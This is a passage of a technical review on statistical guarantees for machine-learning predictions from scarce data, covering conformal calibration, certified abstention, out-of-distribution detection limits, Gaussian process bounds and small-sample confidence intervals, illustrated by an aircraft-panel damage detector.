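The guarantee makes the intervals wider, by roughly a fifth if the model's errors follow a bell curve, as in the example that Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues simulate. Average interval coverage rises to 95%. The guarantee also needs at least 29 calibration examples instead of 9, because with 28, even using the highest score leaves more than a 5% chance that coverage falls below the minimum. A firm with only 20 examples could use the highest score and claim at least 86% interval coverage with 95% confidence. Sánchez-Domínguez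 and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise, in which the user lowers the minimum coverage or the confidence until the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

Vovk had already proved the guarantee for a single predictor in 2012, using the same binomial tail. The newer work adds a procedure for choosing the threshold and software to do it. The split method requires calibration data that are kept out of training, which is a drawback when data are scarce. However, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that no comparable finite-sample guarantee for a single predictor was then known for any other distribution-free method.

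Even a large data set can leave few calibration examples for each threshold. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts structural failure in an aircraft. Engineers want an interval suited to each region of the airframe, but some regions have very few data points.

### Rare classes

Average interval coverage, like an average error rate, can hide a failure on a rare class. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this on four public data sets used to predict the properties of drug molecules. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on half of each data set, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for ten random splits, with a coverage target of 90%.

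| Property predicted | Share in rarer class | Interval coverage of rarer class, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

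On the blood–brain data, overall interval coverage was 90.2%, which masked low coverage on the rarer class. Two other kinds of model, a graph network and a chemical language model, also fell well short on that class, with coverage of 63.3% and 72.4%.

The cause is that most calibration scores come from the common class, which the model handles well, so they pull the shared threshold down. If overall interval coverage is exactly 90%, then

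90% − rare-class coverage = (common share / rare share) × (common-class coverage − 90%).

The maintenance firm has nine sound panels to each damaged one, so the ratio is 9. If the sets contained the truth for 99% of sound panels, they could contain it for only 9% of damaged ones and still have exactly 90% coverage overall. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov present this identity as a way to predict the failure, and its result is within about a percentage point of the blood–brain result. However, it uses the measured coverage of the common class, so the firm can't use it to work out in advance how bad the problem will be.

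The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only that class's calibration examples. Vovk proved that the guarantee then holds within each class. The method worked on all four drug data sets, but on the clinical-trial data the prediction sets contained an average of 1.75 of the two possible labels. At least three quarters of those compounds therefore received both labels, which doesn't help a chemist classify them.

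Using a separate threshold for each label also divides the calibration data. The firm's 100 calibration photographs would include about ten damaged panels, just above the minimum of nine needed to set a threshold. With ten, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and there is still an 11% chance that coverage for damaged panels is below 80%. If the detector had a separate label for lightning burns, a single burn photograph would not be enough to set its threshold, so every prediction set would have to include "burn".

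In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tried to set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. A trained classifier has a row of weights for each class, and classes with similar rows are easily confused. Octadion and colleagues used the classes that had calibration data to learn how the geometry of these rows relates to the threshold each class needs. They then predicted a correction for the remaining classes, shrank it to about a tenth of its size, and recalibrated the overall level.

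In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all the calibration data for 300 classes were removed. The correction raised interval coverage for the worst of these by 5.8 percentage points without enlarging the average set. The 95% interval for this gain is 0.6 to 11.0 points, so the true benefit could be slight. Applying the predicted corrections at full strength did serious harm. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with many rare species, the method selected no correction and so produced no gain.

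Scarce data also make such a method hard to test. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, Octadion and colleagues could not show an improvement in the worst class, even when they chose thresholds using the test answers. The formal guarantee holds only on average over the classes that supplied calibration data. For classes that supplied none, the improvement has been shown in experiments but not proved.

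### Abstention with a guaranteed error rate

When the detector outputs both labels, it has in effect abstained. The 90% conformal guarantee covers these outputs and the single-label answers together, so the single-label answers alone may be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose half the photographs get both labels. Those sets always contain the right label, so all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 20%. In the blood–brain experiment with one threshold, single-label answers were right 89.7% of the time overall but only 58.4% of the time for the rarer class.

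A firm that wants to control the error rate among accepted cases needs a different procedure. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a finished classifier and any measure of its confidence, such as the probability of its top label. The classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. They choose the threshold from m labelled calibration examples as follows:

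1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold, and compute the exact binomial bound on the error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. If not, try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m steps (rounded up).

If the threshold is fixed in advance, the accepted examples are a random sample of the cases the system would accept in use, so the binomial bound applies. Because the procedure tries several thresholds, Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the permitted risk δ by the number of steps, as the firm divided it among 20 versions of its detector.

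A test of this method used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and a network that was right 93.5% of the time. With about 5,000 calibration pictures and a target error of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. The 1% limit was guaranteed with 99.9% confidence. That guarantee would have been impossible with a much smaller calibration set, because it requires more than 900 answered calibration pictures even if all the answers are right.

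With the firm's 100 calibration photographs, the search takes seven steps. For a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, each step's bound uses a seventh of δ, the allowed 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The firm would then have to accept at least 97 of the 100 photographs without error. The published proof is a sketch that treats each threshold as fixed, although the search chooses it using the results of earlier steps. To account for this, the firm could divide δ among all 100 thresholds it might have chosen, but it would then need 149 error-free photographs, more than it has.

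Several of the 2026 studies use fixed-sequence testing, a correction that needs fewer examples. The firm lists its thresholds in advance, starts with the strictest, and moves down the list until one fails. It can test each threshold at the full δ, because certifying any bad threshold would require first passing the earliest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. With this method, 59 error-free photographs above the first threshold are enough to certify it.

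### Too few examples to certify

These procedures can also end without certifying any threshold. The detector must then abstain on everything, which is safe but useless. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely certification is before anyone collects the calibration data. It finds the largest number of errors that keeps the binomial bound under the target, then computes the probability that a system with a given true error rate makes no more errors than that.

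A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 accepted calibration examples to have an 80% chance of getting a certificate for a target of 10%. For separate certificates for 50 groups, all valid together with 95% confidence, each group needs 450. The gap between the true error rate and the target matters far more than the number of groups. When the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 examples, or about 670,000 in all. A firm with few data should therefore avoid setting a target close to the error rate it expects.

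Merging groups reduces the number of examples needed, but can make the certificates less useful. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within meaningful categories of user requests, the share of requests the system could answer under a certificate fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

Sometimes the system's error rate, not the amount of data, makes heavy abstention unavoidable. In the best case, every input the system declines is one it would have got wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this to show that a system with error rate μ and target α must abstain on at least

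(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its inputs. A language model that extracted names from text with a 24% error rate would have to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to reach 10%. Across 716 combinations of model, data set and confidence score, Kotte could certify only 51 to 80 at strict targets, depending on the bound.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, faced the same difficulty when choosing recordings of safe behaviour to train simulated robots on. For each task, they used 200 yes-or-no safety labels to try to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the chosen recordings were unsafe. Their procedure certified the selection for four of 15 tasks and abstained on the other 11.

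They also point out that the 10% risk is the probability that the procedure issues a certificate and the certificate is false. If it issues one in only a fifth of runs, up to half of those certificates could be false without violating the guarantee. The same problem applies to any procedure that can refuse to issue a certificate.

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated choosing the threshold at which the observed calibration error meets the target, without applying a bound. With 200 calibration examples and a 5% target, the true error rate among accepted cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. When thresholds were certified with a valid bound, the error rate never exceeded the target in these simulations, but almost no cases were accepted at that target. On real recordings of faulty machines, where the detectors were weak,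 the certified rules abstained on nearly every case even with a 20% target.

### When exchangeability fails unnoticed

A certificate depends only on the calibration data, so it stays the same when the population changes. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different error rates. When they mixed all six in both calibration and testing, rules based on the exact bound exceeded their target in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules exceeded a 10% target in 27% of trials, though the permitted risk of exceeding it was 10%.

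Their tests on computer-generated images show that the results depend heavily on which groups are missing from the calibration data. They calibrated a detector of fake images on some image generators and tested it on three others, with a target of 20%. The detector stayed within the target whenever the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and exceeded it whenever the test included all three. Setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest reduced failures in the simulation from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the share of accepted cases from 62% to 2%. This method gives no guarantee for a group that nobody has sampled.

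Kotte found similar failures when moving language models between data sets. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and a method that adjusts the threshold as new results arrive also failed. The test was severe, because in all these transfers the model's error rate on the new data was above the target before any abstention.

Priye and colleagues studied a system that sorts user requests by purpose, with a target of 90% correct. When 30% of requests fell outside the purposes it covered, only 75.3% of its accepted answers were right. Adjusting the calibration data to match the new mix of requests, which was known, raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests.

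A change in the correct answers for the same inputs is worse, because the inputs look just as they did before. The firm would face this if a new safety rule reclassified some shallow dents as damage. Only fresh labels can reveal such a change, and detecting a small change takes many of them. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

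### Averages and individual inputs

Even with perfect exchangeability, a guarantee averaged over inputs provides little assurance about an unfamiliar input. Like the bound on average error, it can hold while the prediction sets are wrong on every night photograph, if such photographs are rare enough.

Vovk proved that no useful method can give the firm a 90% guarantee for each individual photograph, whatever the population, when each exact input has zero probability of recurring, as with measurements on a continuous scale. For a classifier, such a method would have to include each possible label in the set at least 90% of the time, whether or not the label was plausible. For a model that predicts a number, the interval would have to be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

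The reason is that a finite sample almost never includes the exact input in question. One could change the correct answers in a region around that input so small that the calibration data would almost certainly look the same. The method would have to be right in both populations using data that don't distinguish them, so it must allow for every answer. Guarantees for individual inputs therefore need further assumptions, for example that similar photographs have similar labels.

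The average doesn't include photographs from outside the calibration population. If the firm calibrated on painted metal and then photographed a carbon-fibre panel, the detector might give "no damage" a probability of 99%. The conformal procedure would output that single label, and an abstention rule based on the same probability would accept it. To catch such a case, the detector needs a score for how unfamiliar the photograph is that doesn't depend on the detector's confidence in its answer.

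## Mathematical proof: error far from the data and the limits of detecting it

None of the guarantees so far covers a photograph of a carbon-fibre panel if all the firm's data show painted metal. As in Vovk's proof, two functions can agree on every example and still differ by any amount at a new input. Any guarantee for an input away from the data therefore depends on an assumption about how the correct answers behave there.

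### Distance and slope

The simplest assumption limits how fast the answers can change as the input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance.

Suppose the firm trains a model g to predict how far a panel bends under a load, and the true relation is f. If xᵢ is the example nearest to a new input x, then

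|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_g) × distance(x, xᵢ).

Between xᵢ and x, the true value changes by at most L_f times the distance and the model's prediction by at most L_g times the distance. The error grows most if they change in opposite directions, so the bound adds the two slopes. For example, the nearest test might have used a load of 40 kg, where the model was wrong by 0.1 mm. If the true slope is at most 0.02 mm per kg and the model's slope is at most 0.03 mm per kg, the error at 60 kg is at most 0.1 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.1 mm.

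The firm can often work out a limit on L_g from the model. L_f is a property of the panels, and data can only show that an assumed value is too low. Two tests 10 kg apart that differ by 0.15 mm prove that L_f is at least 0.015 mm per kg, but the curve could still be steeper somewhere between them. If the panel buckles at 50 kg, the bound at 60 kg can be false even though every test up to 40 kg was consistent with it.

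Labels jump from "no damage" to "damage", so a proof about a classifier needs a different assumption. If photographs with different correct labels are always more than a distance r apart, every photograph within r of a labelled one has the same correct label.

### How many examples it takes to fill a space

These bounds are useful only near an example, so the firm might try to collect examples near every possible input. Suppose each input consists of d measurements, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the firm wants every possible input to lie within 0.1 of some example in each measurement. Each example then covers a d-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. Covering all possible inputs takes at least (1/0.2)ᵈ = 5ᵈ examples, and a regular grid of 5ᵈ examples is enough.

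| Measurements per input | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

The firm's 2,000 training examples would be enough for four measurements but not for five. These figures also assume that the firm can place its examples on a grid, whereas randomly drawn examples leave gaps and overlap. With ten measurements, an input could differ from its nearest example by 0.1 in all of them, a straight-line distance of 0.32.

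A grey-scale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 measurements, and 5^10,000 has 6,990 digits. Photographs of aircraft panels occupy a tiny part of that space, so the firm would need far fewer than 5^10,000 photographs, but nobody knows how many. Researchers often measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels, and they need experiments to find out whether those distances predict error.

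### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression replaces the fixed slope limit with a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the answers at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−distance(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their answers are nearly unrelated. Given examples with answers y and measurement noise of variance σ², the model predicts a mean μ and a variance s² at each new input:

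μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of examples, k(x) lists the values between x and each example, and I is the identity matrix. The variance starts at k(x, x), and the data reduce it by the second term. Far from every example, the values in k(x) approach zero, so the reduction does too, and the variance returns to k(x, x). With one noise-free example and a length scale of 1, the standard deviation s is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 from the example, 0.80 at 1 and 0.99 at 2, compared with 1 without any data.

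The answers y do not appear in the formula for the variance, so the firm can compute s before running any tests and use it to decide which to run. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that always testing where s is largest gathers at least 63% of the information that the best plan of the same size would. The drawback is that surprising answers do not raise s once the kernel is fixed.

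Srinivas and colleagues also turn the variance into an error bound. Suppose nature drew the true function f from the assumed Gaussian process, and the firm cares about M possible inputs. With confidence 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β × s(x), where β = 2 ln(M/δ).

Given the data, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), so the chance that it lies more than √β standard deviations from the mean is at most e^(−β/2). The chance that this happens at any of M inputs is therefore at most M × e^(−β/2), which equals δ for the chosen β. At 95% confidence, the multiplier √β is 2.4 for one input, 4.5 for a thousand and 5.8 for a million.

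A robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, so controlling one safely requires an error bound that holds at all of them. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, apply the formula to a grid of inputs. To cover the points in between, they add (L_f + L_g) times the grid spacing, as in the Lipschitz bound, and a similar allowance for changes in s. The grid needs no data, so it can be very fine. With 10,000 grid points the multiplier is 4.9, and with ten billion it is only 7.2. However, s remains large wherever examples are missing, so a tight bound everywhere still requires examples throughout the input space.

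### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

To use either bound, the firm has to know the kernel and the noise level beforehand. The 2019 bound also requires the slope limit L_f. A limit that holds with high probability can be derived from the kernel, but if the kernel is wrong, the limit will be wrong too.

Suppose the firm assumes a length scale of 1, but the true length scale is 0.25, so the function varies four times as fast as assumed. With one noise-free example at a distance of 0.5, the 95% bound is 2.45 × 0.47 = 1.15. The actual error has a standard deviation of 1.24 and exceeds the bound 35% of the time. The firm could not discover the mistake from a single example, which gives no information about the length scale. More examples would help if some were close together, but a few widely spaced ones would fit both length scales about equally well.

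Some functions are too rough for this approach. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, for example, produces curves so jagged that they have a slope almost nowhere. It violates the conditions under which Srinivas and colleagues extend their results to infinitely many inputs, and they conjecture that no similar result holds for it.

They also prove a version that doesn't treat f as a random draw. It covers every function whose "norm", a measure of roughness relative to the kernel, is finite, and requires the noise to stay within a known limit. The multiplier becomes

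√β = √(2 × norm² + 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ)),

where t is one more than the number of examples and γ is the most information that t examples could provide. With 29 examples, 95% confidence and γ as low as 1, the multiplier is above 280, which makes the bound useless except where s is tiny. The two versions also cover different functions, because a random draw from the process almost always has an infinite norm.

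Lederer and colleagues report that users typically replace such constants with rules of thumb that have no theoretical basis. Srinivas and colleagues found that their method was better at searching for the maximum of a simulated function when they cut β to a fifth of the value in their theorem. Cutting β is reasonable when the goal is a good search, but the theorem then no longer guarantees the error bound. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), published two years after their first bound, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche still listed as an open challenge the need for prior knowledge that many real tasks lack.

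### Learners that know what they know

A learner can avoid unjustified answers by answering only when its assumptions and data leave no other possibility. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this requirement. The learner is given a class of functions that contains the true one. An adversary chooses the true function and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit, because otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering.

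Suppose the time for a repair job is a linear function of the damage, with a fixed number of hours per dent, per crack and per burn, and the learner has to find those three numbers. A job with one of each took three hours, and a job with a single dent took one. The learner can subtract the second time from the first to predict that a job with one crack and one burn takes two hours, although its data include no such job. It cannot calculate the time for a burn alone, so it outputs "I don't know".

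Each time the learner answers "I don't know", it gains a job that is not a combination of earlier ones. With d unknown numbers there can be at most d such jobs, so here the learner answers "I don't know" at most three times. It can also give answers far from its data. A job with 50 dents is unlike either of the first two jobs, yet the learner can calculate that it takes 50 hours. A method based only on distance from the data would have rejected this job.

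For any finite class with noise-free answers, the learner can keep every function that agrees with the data so far, answer only when all of them give the same output, and otherwise reply "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one function, so the number of these replies is at most one less than the size of the class.

Noise and richer classes raise the limit quickly. The method Li and colleagues describe needs 738 "I don't know" outputs to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For linear functions with noise, the limit grows roughly as d³/ε⁴ instead of d. Rules of the form "report damage only if all of these features are present" are harder still. With 40 yes-or-no features, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong could need on the order of a million "I don't know" outputs.

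The accuracy guarantee also fails if the true function is outside the class. For example, if a mechanic saves time by fixing two defects in one visit, the total repair time is no longer the sum of the times for each defect, and the learner may give wrong answers without outputting "I don't know".

### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

The damage detector has no small class of functions known to contain the truth. The firm could settle for less and train a separate rule that only decides whether a photograph is familiar. It has examples of familiar photographs and none of unfamiliar ones. If a share α of the photographs in use are unfamiliar, the rule's error rate is

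(1 − α) × (share of familiar photographs rejected) + α × (share of unfamiliar photographs accepted).

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when an algorithm can bring this error close to the lowest possible value as it gets more examples. They require a single rate of improvement to hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration. No algorithm can meet this requirement if all pairs are allowed.

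The difficulty comes from overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A blurred photograph might show either painted metal or carbon fibre. The best rule accepts such photographs if carbon fibre is rare and rejects them if it is common. The firm's examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to choose one rule for both. Fang and colleagues prove that success requires a single rule that is nearly best at both accepting familiar inputs and rejecting unfamiliar ones, which overlap usually prevents.

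Detection can be impossible to learn even when the populations do not overlap. The second impossibility result in the same work concerns sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but it does not guarantee this for detection if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs and can flag any given one. For fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping populations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are so many possible photographs that meeting it gives the firm no practical assurance. Similar results hold for detectors that only rank inputs by familiarity.

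Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the non-overlapping case is even harder than this. Detection is impossible in general, even if the algorithm can use any rule and keep drawing examples with no limit set in advance. For every algorithm, there are non-overlapping populations on which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share is 10%, the expected error is at least 9%, compared with 10% from accepting every input. Their proof also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper about when detection is learnable.

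For example, a detector might be trained on 300 of a million equally common photographs. In one case, all million are familiar. In another, the only unfamiliar one is a photograph outside the 300. The 300 examples are almost certain to look the same in both cases. A rule that accepts photographs outside the 300 accepts the only unfamiliar photograph in the second case, and a rule that rejects them raises a false alarm on nearly every photograph in the first.

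The same work gives conditions under which detection becomes possible:

| What the user knows beforehand | Do enough examples eventually suffice? | Can the user fix the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The populations do not overlap | No | No |
| A minimum gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
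| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As above, and the familiar population has a density | Yes | No |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The smoothness condition works because a density that changes slowly must be low near the other population, so few inputs lie close to the border.

When the gap is known, the rule accepts an input if it is no further than the gap from some example, and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only mistakes are false alarms on familiar inputs that are further than the gap from every example.

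The number of examples needed depends on the dimension, as it did when filling space. Suppose familiar inputs lie in the unit cube, and every unfamiliar input differs from each of them by more than 0.2 in at least one measurement. Dividing the cube into 5ᵈ cells with sides of 0.2, where d is the number of measurements, shows that n random examples keep the average false-alarm rate below 5ᵈ/(2.718 × n), however the familiar inputs are distributed. To guarantee an average of at most 5%, the firm needs 184 examples with two measurements and about 72 million with ten. It would need far fewer if the familiar inputs were concentrated in a few cells, but it would have to know that beforehand.

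Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because the familiar and unfamiliar images in them are well separated. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when the images differ clearly in both content and style, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Good benchmark results are therefore consistent with the impossibility theorems, but they do not show that the firm's own unfamiliar photographs will be as easy to separate from familiar ones.

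### Error bounds under distribution shift

The firm may have plenty of night photographs that nobody has labelled. It could use them to ask how high the detector's average error at night might be, instead of judging each photograph separately. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. If S is the source population (day) and T the target population (night), every classifier h in a chosen class satisfies

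error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two populations differ, based on how often classifiers in the class disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has a disagreement rate by day and one at night, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of day error and night error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

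To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. At night, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher at night than by day. By day, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their daytime rate of disagreement is at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, because the day and night errors of h* sum to λ.

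The firm can estimate the divergence without labels, for instance by training a classifier to tell day photographs from night ones, but the guarantee needs a lot of data. For linear classifiers with nine input features, which have a VC dimension of 10, the allowance for sampling error exceeds 100% with 2,000 unlabelled photographs from each population. Reducing the allowance to five percentage points takes about two million photographs from each.

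λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled photographs, however many there are, because it depends on the correct answers at night. The new safety rule that reclassified shallow dents is an extreme case, because the divergence stays at zero while the correct labels change. If the rule changes the correct label on 8% of photographs, any classifier's error rates under the old and new rules add up to at least 8%, so λ is at least 8%. The detector's error rate could then rise from 3% to 11%.

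*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence against the common assumption that λ is tiny. The evidence concerns a popular method that trains a network to make the two populations look alike. λ was much higher on the features this method learned than on those of a standard pretrained network. Reducing the divergence therefore does not always improve the bound. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that λ can be removed from the formula, but the term that replaces it compares the correct labelling rules of the two populations, which also requires night labels.

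Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the difficulty extends beyond this bound. Without labels from the target population, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the two populations look similar and some classifier in the class does well on both. Both requirements remain even if identical photographs are assumed to have the same correct label by day and at night. They also showed that a common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target population, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the available data.

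Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled target examples reduce the number of labelled source examples needed to that of ordinary learning. Even under very strong assumptions, though, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger.

The firm would do better to label a few dozen randomly drawn night photographs. The exact binomial bound then applies to night work without any assumption about how night photographs resemble daytime ones.

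## Controlled experiments: estimating error from few tests

Suppose the firm labels 30 randomly drawn night photographs and the detector gets all of them right. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate. Many engineers would use a simpler textbook formula, which here gives an interval of zero width around an error rate of zero. To measure how often such formulas fail, researchers can choose a true error rate, simulate many small test sets from it, and count how often each method's interval contains it.

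### Intervals from a few test cases

The textbook formula is the normal-approximation interval. If r is the observed error rate in n tests, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

Error estimates often rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how well this works for small tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in total. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

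With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller data sets. After a perfect score, the interval has zero width because r(1 − r) is zero. After a nearly perfect score, it can include error rates below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the test set, also gives zero width after a perfect score because every redrawn set has a perfect score too.

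The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the formula does much worse for an accurate system. If the detector's true error rate is 3%, it has a 40% chance of a perfect score on 30 photographs. At that error rate, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 60% of the time with 30 tests, and about 80% with 100.

The same experiment covered three alternatives:

- The Wilson interval keeps every error rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. It uses the spread that p itself would produce, so it never shrinks to nothing.
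- The Clopper–Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the exact binomial bound.
- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, updates this with the test results, and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

| Errors in tests | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 11.2% |
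| 1 in 30 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 17.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% |
| 9 in 300 | 1.1% to 4.9% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 1.4% to 5.6% | 1.6% to 5.6% |

Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so their coverage exceeded the nominal level. The simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average, so the Bayesian result is weaker evidence than the Wilson result. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

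The Wilson interval also achieves its stated coverage only on average across true error rates. With a true error rate of 0.5% and 30 tests, even one error puts the lower limit above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time. These misses overstate the error rate, which is safer than understating it. A firm that has to guarantee a limit whatever the true rate still needs the exact method.

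Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but they see no reason to prefer it there, since the alternatives are as easy to compute and work at least as well. It is also hard to know beforehand how many examples are enough, and large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tasks that need their own intervals.

Their simulations also covered clusters of questions, such as several about one passage of text. They gave each passage its own accuracy, scattered around the overall one. A standard correction that widens the normal-approximation interval for clustering still gave too little coverage on small data sets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage gave the right coverage at all sizes. Again, the simulated data came from the model that the method assumed. A firm with ten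 photographs of each panel could instead count each panel as one test, which needs no such model.

Differences between questions matter less when the goal is to measure accuracy on a fixed benchmark. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied systems that generate up to 64 answers to a question and keep the one that a scoring program ranks highest. About three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer was correct came from differences between questions. An evaluator can avoid that part of the uncertainty by testing the system repeatedly on every question in the benchmark. On 100 questions, their method needed 79,133 generated answers to estimate accuracy for every number of answers up to 64, compared with 192,000 for a design based on the exact binomial interval. In all 3,255 runs on stored answers with known accuracy, the method's intervals contained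 the correct value. The maintenance firm can't use this approach because it wants to estimate accuracy on future photographs, and the 300 it has are only a sample.

### Cross-validation on small samples

A firm with only 100 labelled photographs may not want to set any aside for testing. Cross-validation lets it use every photograph for both training and testing, as Bouarfa and colleagues did with their 55 photographs of dents. The firm splits its photographs into, say, ten parts (folds). For each fold, it trains a detector on the other nine and tests it on that fold.

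The procedure trains ten detectors, none of which the firm will finally use. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, therefore distinguish the error of one trained model from the average error of the models the same algorithm would produce from data sets of the same size. Cross-validation more naturally estimates the average. The difference is often negligible but can be substantial for flexible models with many inputs.

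In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how far cross-validation estimates fall from a classifier's real accuracy. He simulated two classes of points that a simple classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier on a small sample, and measured its real accuracy on 10,000 new points. With 100 examples, 90% of the estimates were within about 10 percentage points of the real accuracy. A binomial calculation for 100 independent tests gives 7 points for the same range. Errors on brain-imaging data were at least as large as in the simulation, and the median sample size in the 642 studies he surveyed was 89.

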